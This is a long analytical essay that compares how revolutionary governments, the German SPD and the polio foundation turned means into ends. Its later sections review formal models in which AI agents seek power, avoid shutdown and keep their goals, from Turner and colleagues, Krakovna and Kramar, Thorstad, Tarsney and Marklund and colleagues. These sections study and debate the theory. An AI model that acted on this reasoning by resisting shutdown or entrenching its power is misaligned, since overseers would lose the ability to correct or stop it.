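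The lasting change came after Mao's death in September 1976. By late 1978 some villages in Anhui province were dividing collective land among families. The party meeting that December, which historians usually treat as the start of reform, still formally prohibited household farming, but local leaders allowed it. Harvests rose, so the central leadership accepted the practice. By the end of 1983 nearly all rural households farmed under their own contracts, although the land remained collectively owned. Central planning shrank more slowly. In 1992 the party adopted the goal of a "socialist market economy", and later in the decade it closed or sold many state firms, which eliminated tens of millions of jobs.

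The party did not loosen political control to the same extent. On 30 March 1979 Deng Xiaoping, by then the party's most powerful leader, set out Four Cardinal Principles that nobody was to question: the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. A day earlier the police had arrested Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had called for democracy in a wall poster. Over the next two decades the party interpreted "socialism" and "Marxism" loosely enough to admit private employers as members, but it never allowed a rival to its leadership.

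### Why the timing does not fit

China's reforms began around the time it went to war with Vietnam. Zhang, in *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam*, dates the decision to attack to late 1978, and Chinese troops crossed the border on 17 February 1979. Soviet forces still faced China in the north. One could argue that the party turned to markets because it needed a richer country to support a stronger army.

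But China chose the war with Vietnam and withdrew within a month. Nguyen and Asselin relay an official's account in which Deng persuaded sceptical colleagues that Moscow would not join in, and that a limited attack would show the Soviets that China could stand up to them. Leaders who feared for their own survival would hardly have taken that risk. China had also just agreed to open full diplomatic relations with the United States, once its most powerful enemy. The Soviet threat predated the reforms, and in the 1960s Mao had responded to it by becoming more radical.

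A change in who held power fits the dates much better. Wang describes how more than 4,000 officials discussed the party's verdict on its own history in late 1980 and disagreed most about how to judge Mao's mistakes. Most of them had only recently regained their positions after the purges of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign from 1966 against supposed enemies within the party, so they had personal reasons to distrust radical campaigns. Deng was no newcomer, though. He had joined the party in the 1920s and had defended household farming in 1962, so he didn't need to change his mind in 1978, when Mao was no longer there to overrule him.

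The party could also risk experimenting because it had destroyed the landlords and other independent groups long before it let private business grow. In the podcast interview, Way agreed that this probably helps explain why markets have not weakened its rule, though he noted that Mexico's and Iran's regimes lasted without eliminating private business. He said China's capitalists have an enormous stake in the existing regime. Nicaragua's business owners had built their wealth before the revolution and had much less reason to be loyal.

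### Was national strength the real goal?

Deng's defenders can reply that the party never lost its goal. On this view, the founders wanted above all to make China strong, united and free of foreign control. Collective farming was a means to that end, and the party replaced it when it failed. Deng made a similar argument, saying that poverty was not socialism and that socialism's task was to develop the productive forces.

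There is much truth in this, but it fits Deng better than Mao. Way contrasts Mao with Chiang Kai-shek, his nationalist rival from the 1920s on. Both men opposed foreign domination. Chiang allied with regional warlords, which let him build a unified state fairly quickly. Mao also attacked the landowning gentry, and by 1935 his enemies had almost wiped out the Communist Party. A movement that wanted only a strong China would probably have chosen Chiang's method. Attacking landlords won peasant recruits, so it could also have been a means, but it was a very dangerous one.

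Mao's own summary of his life is further evidence that he cared about more than national strength. According to Wang, he told colleagues in June 1976 that he had done two things: driven out the Japanese and Chiang's forces, and carried out the Cultural Revolution. The first made China independent, while the second threw its government and schools into chaos in the name of class struggle. Wang also argues that Mao supported the Khmer Rouge mainly to vindicate the Cultural Revolution, and that this support ended as a strategic failure for his successors.

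National strength was therefore one of several founding goals, and the party kept it. After 1978 it put off two others, common ownership and equality. In 1987 it declared that China was in the "primary stage of socialism", which would last at least a hundred years from the 1950s. The old economic goal thus remains unfinished, with a deadline beyond the lifetimes of the current leaders.

It is harder to say whether party rule is still a means to national strength. The two usually go together. Deng said in 1992 that the party would not have survived the protests of 1989 without the gains from reform, so growth also protected its power. In 1989, the leadership sent the army against demonstrators in Beijing and accepted the foreign sanctions that followed. Levitsky and Way emphasize the role of veterans of the Long March, the Communists' retreat across China in the 1930s, who saw the protests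 as a fight that only one side could win. They may have believed that China would fall apart without the party. But these veterans were founders, and many of them had supported the market reform, which was by then more than ten years old. Even so, they would not put party rule at risk.

The table separates Nicaragua's two periods, because Ortega's conduct was so different in each.

| Case | Threat | Goals kept | Power kept | Best explanation |
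|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, 1975–1979 | Vietnam, which the regime provoked | Nearly all, until the invasion | No; Vietnam overthrew the regime | An unfinished task, pursued with little regard for safety |
| Nicaragua, 1979–1990 | The Contras and the United States | Some land reform and social programmes, and competitive elections | No; the Sandinistas left office but kept the army command and property | A gamble on an election, with a defeat they could afford |
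| Nicaragua, since 2007 | No armed enemy at first; mass protests in 2018 | Some social programmes, but not the original plan for the economy or fair elections | Yes, by Ortega and his family | A change of members, and possibly a change of goal in Ortega |
| China, since 1978 | Soviet hostility, but no serious challenge to party rule until 1989 | National strength, but not collective farming or most central planning | Yes | A change in which founders held power; party rule may still be a means to national strength |

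## A socialist party and a polio charity

Most of the rulers discussed so far had fought wars and commanded armies, so it is hard to tell how much of their attachment to power came from fear. Organisations that never governed a state offer a comparison. If officials with no armed enemies also put their organisation's survival ahead of its purpose, then displacement can happen without a counterrevolution. The German socialists before the First World War faced a hostile government but no civil war, and the American polio charity had no human enemy and largely defeated the disease it fought.

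### How officials take over a party

In 1912 the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) was the largest socialist party in the world and won a third of the national vote. In *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model*, Nettl describes its opposition to the imperial state as total. The party's programme anticipated the end of capitalism, but its leaders were cautious in practice.

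In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels traced such caution to organisation itself. He had been an active SPD member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). Workers are weak when they act alone, he argued, so they have to organise. But ten thousand people cannot meet at short notice to settle every question, so they elect delegates. At first they keep the delegates under tight control. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a leader needed written authority signed by every member to negotiate with employers, and many early English unions picked delegates by rotation or by lot.

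The work soon becomes too complicated for this. Officials need to understand labour law, public finance and parliamentary procedure, and in 1906 the SPD opened a school in Berlin to train them. Of the 141 students for whom Michels gives figures, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual work. Training and experience make leaders hard to replace, and leaders take advantage of this. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in Italy's parliament resigned after disagreeing with ordinary members about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them.

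So far this is an argument about entrenchment. Michels summed it up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", which became known as the iron law of oligarchy. In the original German, he claimed only that organisation brings a tendency to oligarchy, as Drochon points out in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*.

Displacement begins when officials come to depend on the party for their living. A factory worker who takes a party salary stops living like a factory worker, and his children grow up middle class. If the police closed the party down, he would lose his income. He therefore avoids whatever might endanger the party, even when its doctrine requires a fight or its members want one. In Michels's words, quoted by Drochon, the party "gradually becomes an end-in-itself". Michels did not think this required bad faith, and he believed that most leaders meant well.

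His argument combines two of the five explanations. Professionals who join for a career replace unpaid enthusiasts, which is a change of members. Michels also thought that years in office altered the leaders' outlook, which would be a change of goal. But an official who protects the party only to keep his salary still values it as a means, though now to a private end.

Michels's mentor, Max Weber, sent him objections in December 1910. Weber denied that power is always conservative, citing the Jacobins of the French Revolution, and he thought members and officials had some control over each other. Later critics have added that most SPD members probably wanted better living conditions more than a revolution. If so, leaders who talked about revolution but worked for reform were doing what their members wanted. Michels was badly placed to judge this, because his branch, in the university town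 of Marburg, consisted mainly of small craftsmen.

### The war credits of 1914

The SPD had long condemned war as a product of capitalism, and it held anti-war demonstrations on 28 and 29 July 1914. On 3 August a clear majority of its members of parliament decided to approve war loans, and the next day the members voted for the loans unanimously. According to 1914-1918-online, the party also accepted a political truce that meant abandoning the class struggle.

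Michels later attributed the party's failure to oppose the war to the process he had described. He wrote this after the event, so it is an interpretation rather than a prediction. But the diary of Friedrich Ebert, the party's co-chairman and chief administrator, provides good evidence for part of it. Buse published the diary with a commentary in *Ebert and the Coming of World War I*. As war approached, the leadership sent Ebert and a colleague to Switzerland in case the government attacked the party, and they began planning how to communicate with Germany from exile. The party had already assured the government on 29 July that it planned no strikes or sabotage. Buse concludes that an "overriding concern with the existence of the organization" shaped the party's tactics, along with its ideology and its growing integration into German life.

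The leaders had reason to fear the state, which had outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890. In 1910 the party had learned that the authorities might break it up and arrest its leaders despite their parliamentary immunity. The government planned no such attack in 1914, but the leaders did not know that, so their conduct in the last days of July fits the continuing-threat explanation well.

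It also fits the unfinished-task explanation. Ebert told his constituents in January 1915 that capitalist competition had caused the war and that socialism had been too weak to stop it. Like many Marxists of his time, he expected that capitalism would mature and the socialists would eventually win a majority. For someone who believed this, keeping the party intact until then was a sensible means to the original goal.

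Many deputies also had reasons that had little to do with the party's survival. They thought the war against tsarist Russia was defensive, and they hoped for the political recognition they had long been denied. Hugo Haase, the other co-chairman, had opposed the loans in the party's private debate, and even as he announced the party's support in *The Socialists Support the War* (Haase, 1914), he blamed imperialist policies. France's socialists had a much smaller party with fewer paid officials, yet they voted for their country's war loans on the same day. If salaries and offices had been the main reason for the German vote, the French party should have been harder to win over.

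The truce is better evidence for Michels than the vote is. The leaders soon learned that no arrests were coming, yet the majority kept cooperating with the government. Buse cites a historian who finds it understandable that the socialists helped defend the country, but not that they gave up all opposition. The policy did not even keep the party together. Its radical left broke away and in 1917 helped found the Independent Social Democratic Party, with Haase as one of its leaders.

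A change of leaders cannot explain the party's caution either. Ebert succeeded August Bebel, one of the party's founders, after Bebel died in 1913, but the German delegates had already opposed direct action against war at the 1907 international socialist congress in Stuttgart.

### A union whose leaders lost elections

The sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an exception to the iron law, a large union that stayed democratic for a long time. This was the International Typographical Union, which organised printers in North America. It had two political parties that competed for its offices, and members regularly voted incumbents out. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* describes their 1956 book of that name as an extended rebuttal of Michels.

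Lipset and his colleagues traced this to several conditions. Strong local unions had existed before the national one and kept much of their independence. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time with one another, so they formed clubs and friendships that the leadership did not control. These let members discuss union politics and let future candidates practise. Members' interests were also fairly similar, so losing an election was not a disaster for either side.

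Printers were also well paid and respected, so a president who lost could go back to the trade without a great fall in income or status, whereas an SPD official who lost his post might have had to return to a factory. The printers' union is therefore evidence against Michels's law but supports the mechanism behind it, since leaders who had less to lose were more willing to leave. Lipset later wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the study showed how people with comparable personal traits behave differently in different environments.

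Michels himself had named two remedies that democracy tends to produce against oligarchy: better-educated members who can criticise their leaders, and competition between rival groups. Drochon found that the explicit list was gone from the 1925 edition, which appeared when Michels was turning to fascism.

One union is a narrow basis for a general claim, and Lipset, Trow and Coleman chose it because it was unusual. Their study is also better evidence about entrenchment than about displacement. Regular elections let members remove leaders who neglect the union's purpose, but they don't stop members from changing that purpose.

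### When rules become ends

Michels's officials had something to gain from putting the party first. The sociologist Robert Merton (1957) described how a means can become an end without much self-interest, in an essay first published in 1940 and included in *Social Theory and Social Structure*. A bureaucracy works only if its staff apply the rules reliably. To make sure they do, it encourages a stronger attachment to the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load. Pensions and promotion by seniority reward officials who conform.

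Over time, officials transfer their loyalty from the organisation's aims to its rules. They then apply a rule even where it defeats its purpose, because they no longer think of it as having one. Merton called this displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". His phrase is close to a definition of intrinsification, although these officials come to value procedures rather than power.

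Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken this condition by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American ship with an American expedition. The case is less clear than Merton suggests. The officials explained that counting Byrd's base as American soil would mean deciding an international question over which they had no authority, so they may have been thinking about the purpose of their rules.

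Merton allowed that officials also resist change to protect their positions, but he thought pride in their craft was perhaps more important. He noted that even pickpockets enjoy mastering a difficult pocket despite the extra risk. His essay relies on examples like these and does not measure how often the process occurs. But it does describe how years of practice in a secure job can be enough to change officials' goals, without an enemy or a change of staff.

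### The polio foundation after the vaccine

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis came closer to completing its task than any of the revolutionary governments did. Infantile paralysis is an old name for polio, a viral disease that can leave people unable to walk or breathe unaided. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs, announced the foundation in September 1937. In *The Dawn Of The National Foundation For Infantile Paralysis* (The President's Birthday Magazine, 1938), he said his reason was the growing number of "ruined lives" caused by epidemics.

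The foundation paid for research and patient care with money raised through an appeal called the March of Dimes. According to the March of Dimes' own history, the comedian Eddie Cantor coined the name when he asked radio listeners to send dimes to the White House. Thousands of volunteers collected donations and helped patients in their towns.

On 12 April 1955 the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked. Reporters asked what the foundation would do next. In an oral history from Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled him answering that mental health was the country's greatest single problem and that the foundation was considering moving into it. In 1958 it chose arthritis and birth defects instead, along with research on viruses and disorders of the nervous system. It promised to keep helping polio patients for as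 long as they needed it. In her *My Day* column of 8 January 1958, Eleanor Roosevelt was delighted that the foundation saw its achievements "not as an ending, but as a beginning".

The sociologist David Sills had already studied the foundation and its volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957). His subject raises the question, as Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* puts it, of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job. Sills distinguished the displacement that Michels and Merton described from a succession of goals, in which an organisation adopts a new goal once it has achieved the old one or can no longer pursue it.

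The foundation's history fits succession much better. Its leaders funded the vaccine that made most of its work unnecessary, which people who cared only about keeping their jobs would have been very unlikely to do. The foundation was entrenched in that it outlived its first purpose, but its leaders kept to that purpose until they had nearly achieved it.

It is harder to say whether they then acted from self-preservation. The order of events suggests that they did. O'Connor was looking for a new cause in 1955 and had a different one by 1958, so they seem to have decided to continue before they knew what the foundation would do. But a good manager might have done the same for other reasons, because the foundation had local chapters across the country, experienced fundraisers and close ties to medical researchers, which would have taken years to rebuild. Donors could also stop giving if they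 disliked the new programme.

Four of the five explanations fit this case poorly. The foundation had no enemy, and O'Connor had led it since the beginning, so neither a threat nor a change of members can account for the decision. Some polio work remained, but it did not require a programme on arthritis. Inertia would have kept the old campaign running with less and less to do, but the leaders looked for new work. The remaining explanation is that their goal changed, unless they had always cared about health more broadly and had treated polio as the place to start.

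Their choice of diseases is weak evidence that they wanted to do more than keep the organisation busy. Arthritis already had a national charity, while birth defects had received far less organised attention, so the foundation could add more by working on birth defects. It later gave up its arthritis programme to concentrate on them, though it could have kept both. But its leaders might also have found birth defects a better cause for raising money.

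## A perfectly rational planner

Nobody can be sure what Lenin or Basil O'Connor wanted, so historians can rarely rule out a change of goal. A mathematical model removes this doubt because its author sets the agent's goal and can keep it constant. If such an agent still gathers power and keeps it, holding power for a long time is not by itself evidence that power has become an end.

### Markov decision processes

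Most theorems about power-seeking use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It lists the states the world can be in and the actions available in each. The current state and the chosen action determine how likely each next state is, regardless of what happened earlier. A reward function gives every state a number.

The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how patient the agent is. A reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its full value. A reward ten steps away therefore counts for about a third as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.9, and almost as much when γ is 0.999.

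A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. An optimal policy yields the highest expected total of discounted rewards, so an agent that follows one never makes a mistake in pursuing its reward function.

### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used this framework to define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take many possible reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent starting from a given state would do under each one, and average the results:

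POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is its reward, V(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward that an agent starting in s can earn, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot affect. The fraction turns the total future reward into an average per step. Without it, the figure would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

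Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that can never leave its state collects the same reward at every step, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. If it can move to either of two states and stay in the better one, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

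### A fork and a junction

Imagine an agent at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches outcome A. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, from which it can go on to outcome B, C or D. Once it reaches an outcome, it stays there for ever.

A very patient agent can ignore the single step it spends at the junction, so it goes right whenever the best of the four outcomes is B, C or D. Because the rewards are independent and random, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and the agent goes right three times in four. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare A with the junction and go right half the time, because the extra options beyond the junction would have no value to it.

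The formula gives the junction a power of 3/4 and outcome A a power of 1/2. But the agent then moves on from the junction to whichever of B, C and D it likes best, and its power falls to 1/2, just as if it had gone left. The model therefore predicts that the agent will acquire power and then give it up. If the agent could also stay at the junction forever, and staying had its own random reward, staying would be the best of the five lasting outcomes only one time in five.

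Displacement can't occur in this model because nothing the agent does can change its reward function. An agent that goes right to reach C still prefers C when it gets to the junction. A revolutionary party that behaved like this agent would take over the state and use it to build the society it wanted, giving up its chance to build a different one.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

The general theorems do not need independent random rewards. Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its reshuffled versions, in which the same numbers go to different states. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes beyond the fork in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward goes to B, C or D.

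They proved that, under certain conditions, the same reasoning applies to much larger environments. If the lasting outcomes on one side of a fork include a copy of those on the other, at least as many reshuffles favour the larger side as the smaller one. For some environments the result holds for any discount rate, but the more widely applicable theorems are about agents so patient that they care only about their long-run average reward.

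The best-known consequence is that most reshuffles make a patient agent avoid being switched off. Programmers often represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, like outcome A, and most environments offer many other places to end up. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The theorems apply only to optimal agents in a finite world that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. In one environment they describe, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also point out that designers usually try to write good reward functions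 instead of picking arbitrary ones.

### Adding rivals

The agent at the fork has no enemies, but most of the revolutionary governments had them. Suppose that an agent produces 0.5 units of whatever it values in each period that it works, and that rivals may destroy it at the end of any period. If it starts work immediately, without defences, it has a 0.90 chance of surviving each period. Its expected output is then 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5 units.

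The agent could instead spend ten periods entirely on defence. It would produce nothing meanwhile, but it would have a 0.99 chance of surviving each period, both then and after it started work. It has about a 90% chance of getting through the ten periods, after which it can expect to produce 50 units. The plan is therefore worth about 45 units, nine times as much as starting work at once.

| Plan | Chance of surviving each period once at work | Expected output |
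|---|---|---|
| Work at once | 0.90 | 5 units |
| Defend for ten periods, then work | 0.99 | About 45 units |
| Defend for ten periods without becoming safer, then work | 0.90 | About 4.5 units |
| Defend for ever | The agent never works | 0 units |

For ten periods, an observer would see the agent strengthen its defences and do no work on its goal. This would look exactly like displacement, even though the agent is defending itself for the sake of that goal. With these numbers, the agent would rather spend up to 229 periods on defence than start work unprotected.

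The planner would not dismantle its defences afterwards either, because that would cut its expected future output from 50 units to 5. Unlike the agent at the junction, which gives up its power in order to achieve its goal, the planner remains entrenched, but it still pursues its original goal.

Many revolutionary governments did not behave like this planner. Levitsky and Way found that they often attacked landlords and foreign powers while still weak, whereas the planner would have secured itself first. The planner would act more like them if pursuing its goals also made it safer, for instance because land reform won it peasant support.

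### Waiting for safety that never comes

The advantage of waiting disappears if defence creates new enemies. A larger army may frighten neighbouring countries, and a political police may turn citizens against the government. If the agent's chance of surviving is still only 0.90 per period when it starts work, ten periods of defence leave it with an expected 4.5 units, slightly less than if it had started at once.

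Making this mistake once does little harm, but the agent may repeat it. If it always believes that ten more periods will make it safe, it compares 45 units with 5 every time and chooses to wait. It keeps waiting until a rival destroys it, and it never produces anything, although its goal has not changed.

A better reasoner would learn from its failed forecasts, but it might learn very slowly. With these numbers, defence is worth trying if it has more than about a 1.2% chance of bringing safety, because the gain from success is much larger than the loss from failure. An agent that began by treating every possible success rate as equally likely would still choose defence after eighty failures in a row, but it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving that long.

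The continuing-threat explanation therefore requires only that rulers repeatedly expect to be safe soon, not that they lie about danger or love power. When the Bolsheviks restricted the press in 1917, they promised to restore its freedom once the new order was secure, and they could have believed this each time they postponed it. A ruler who had simply misjudged when safety would come would start using power for its original purpose once convinced they were safe, which would distinguish them from a ruler who had come to value power itself.

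### Agents that learn their goals

Engineers don't pick reward functions at random, so a result about "most" of them may not apply to a trained system. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to address this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. An agent meets only some situations during training, and many different goals would have led to the same behaviour in all of them. Krakovna and Kramar call these goals the training-compatible goal set.

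Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the end of the level behave identically until someone moves the coin. In an earlier experiment, an agent trained this way ignored the moved coin and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They take a training-compatible goal that makes shutdown the best choice, then swap the rewards for shutdown and another state that the agent can revisit. The altered goal still fits the training, because neither state appeared there. But the agent now prefers to carry on, since it can collect the higher reward repeatedly.

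If the agent can return to n states often enough, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that the agent is patient, and that no reward is negative. It also assumes that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any it met in training. This last assumption is hard to satisfy in everyday use, where an AI agent meets a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar situations.

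If the theorem describes a real system, that system's goal stays the same throughout, unlike that of an agent whose training changes what it values. Its designers might still think it had abandoned its purpose as soon as it had some freedom, if its goal differed from the one they intended. For example, an agent that always wanted to reach the end of the level might seem to have lost interest in coins, although it never wanted them. The theorem therefore supports a prediction of entrenchment but not of displacement.

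### Does counting outcomes predict anything?

The agent at the fork goes right three times in four only because there is one outcome on the left and three on the right. If someone described outcome A in more detail and split it into five versions with independent rewards, the agent would go right only three times in eight, even if its surroundings had not changed.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection with an imaginary place called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around the network but never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

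Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with an awkward choice. If agents would go to Dreamland, engineers could make them safe by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then the number of states does not predict what it will do, yet the theorem relies on the same kind of counting to predict that agents will avoid shutdown.

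He also doubts that we can learn much about an agent with particular goals by reshuffling them. He would help an old woman across the street and would not rob her. If he swapped the values he gives to those two outcomes, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky to be honest. His upbringing made that swap very unlikely, and careful training could do the same for an AI agent.

This also bears on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a goal at random. Thorstad argues that language models are less likely than simple game-playing agents to acquire bizarre goals because they learn from text on almost every subject. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a model can learn what people want without adopting it as a goal, and an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent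 would behave with real access and a task to finish.

An agent can find power useful without pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may help with one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. A reward function can include all these concerns, so the theorems cover agents with scruples. The question is whether such agents are as rare among real systems as they are among reshuffled reward functions.

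Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Entrenchment can be much more modest, as when an agent refuses to give back one password, and Thorstad accepts that agents may try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals.

### Which kinds of power a rational agent wants

In his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a middle position by using decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that such desires bias agents towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. The agents are biased towards, among other things, keeping their present desires and making choices that leave more options open later.

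According to Thorstad, Gallow further argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If power simply means being able to get what one wants without giving anything up, every agent has a use for it.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of the thesis. He asks which sets of probabilities an agent can bring about, such as making one outcome certain or giving two outcomes an even chance each. If one position offers every possibility that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If that position also lets the agent do better whatever it wants, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

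Real choices are rarely that simple, because taking one path usually closes off another. Tarsney proved that, without more information about an agent's goals, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one the agent will probably choose. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

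An agent that dislikes only one of the four outcomes prefers the position that lets it rule that outcome out, because it is then certain of a good result. The position that lets it promote one outcome would give it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to promote it, because that gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Neither position is more powerful for both agents. Similarly, a government that wants only to avoid foreign conquest needs different powers from one that will accept only a classless society.

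The exception is near-absolute power, which lets an agent bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this would give most agents that maximise expected utility reason to seek it, unless the drawbacks of seeking it were too great or they already expected to do very well without it. In a world with many rivals and no prospect of such control, he thinks the thesis may predict little. His argument suggests paying more attention to how much power an agent could plausibly get than to how many goals would make power useful.

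Tarsney also notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has complete power over the order. They become rivals when they want different things and refuse to give way. An entrenched AI agent is therefore most dangerous to people who disagree with its goal.

### Would a rational agent keep its goal?

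All these models assume that the agent's goal will stay the same. Tarsney explicitly assumes that his agents are certain their preferences will not change. The usual defence of the assumption is goal-content integrity, an agent's supposed interest in keeping its present goals.

Even proponents of goal-content integrity allow exceptions, and a direct threat could be another. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a case in which a more powerful AI captures a paperclip-making AI and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If refusing would lead to fewer paperclips than obeying, the captured AI would serve its goal better by giving it up.

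Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that means-rationality, which is choosing suitable means to one's ends, does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Instrumental convergence can rely only on means-rationality because it is supposed to hold for agents with any goals.

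One example in the debate is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, and that night she abandons the goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She never fails to act on the goal while she has it, because she has no chance to eat cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer has the goal and so has no reason to accept.

This fits a common view of means-rationality as a demand for consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, this view allows someone who has an end but does not intend the necessary means to become consistent by adopting the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Some philosophers object that these responses are not equally rational, and that giving up the belief seems the least rational.

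Southan and his co-authors call the most obvious reply the "delay objection". In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, an internet forum, one critic describes a woman called Marian who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose her goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is knowingly rejecting something she needs to achieve that.

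The paper's answer is that Marian cannot fail to achieve a goal she still has by abandoning it, because by the time the wall is left unpainted, painting it is no longer her goal. The critic replies that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means to a goal, rather than in failing to achieve it, and that Marian fails to take those means while she still has the goal.

Much of this disagreement comes down to how an agent evaluates its future. Suppose an agent will make ten paperclips today, and tomorrow can either make ten more or switch its goal to baking cakes. If it judges both days by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10, so it keeps the goal. If it looks only at today, both choices are worth 10 and it has no reason to prefer either. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, and could bake fifty cakes tomorrow, switching is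 worth 60. This last kind of agent would want to adopt the easiest goal it could find.

The planners in Turner and colleagues' models judge their whole future by a single reward function, so they would keep it. The delay objection is persuasive for agents like these, because planning means choosing now for the sake of what happens later. But the objection doesn't show that every intelligent agent must plan this way.

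Southan replied in the discussion that the paper does not assume any of these ways of judging the future and does not predict that agents will abandon their goals. He agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. He claims only that abandoning one is not a failure of means-rationality. When another commenter argued that people will probably build AI systems that protect their own values, as humans do, Southan found this plausible but pointed out that the argument relies on facts about particular systems, not on rationality alone.

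If Southan and his co-authors are right, an agent could gain power for a purpose and then abandon that purpose without any error in its reasoning. But that would not explain why it kept the power. Ronya, for example, has no reason to keep carrying a fork after she gives up cake. An agent that dropped its original goal would keep its power only if it had acquired another goal that required power, had come to value power for itself, or was continuing out of habit.

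## An agent trained to value a means

An agent may also value a means for its own sake from the moment it is deployed, because the people who trained it rewarded the means as well as the end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a small model of this mistake. Their agent gets a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state, and then never leaves that state.

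### Three states and two actions

The model is a Markov decision process with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state the agent gets no reward, and moving usually fails. When a move succeeds, the agent reaches a stepping stone, where it gets a reward of -1 for every step it spends there. Moving from the stepping stone always takes it to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward. The agent can't remain there and immediately returns to the common state.

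Suppose the terminal goal gives a reward of 20 and a move out of the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the terminal goal. The total reward is 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best any policy can do. The worst policy is to reach the stepping stone and stay there, which gives a reward of −1 at every step.

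A state's value includes both its reward and the most the agent can expect to earn afterwards, so it is a mistake to confuse value with reward. The stepping stone has a bad reward but a high value, because an agent there has already got through the long wait. That wait lasts about 100 steps and the agent's time is worth about 0.19 a step, so the stepping stone's value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's.

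Marklund and colleagues define the mixing of the two, which they call conflation, with a share β (beta) that is above 0 and at most 1:

training score = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

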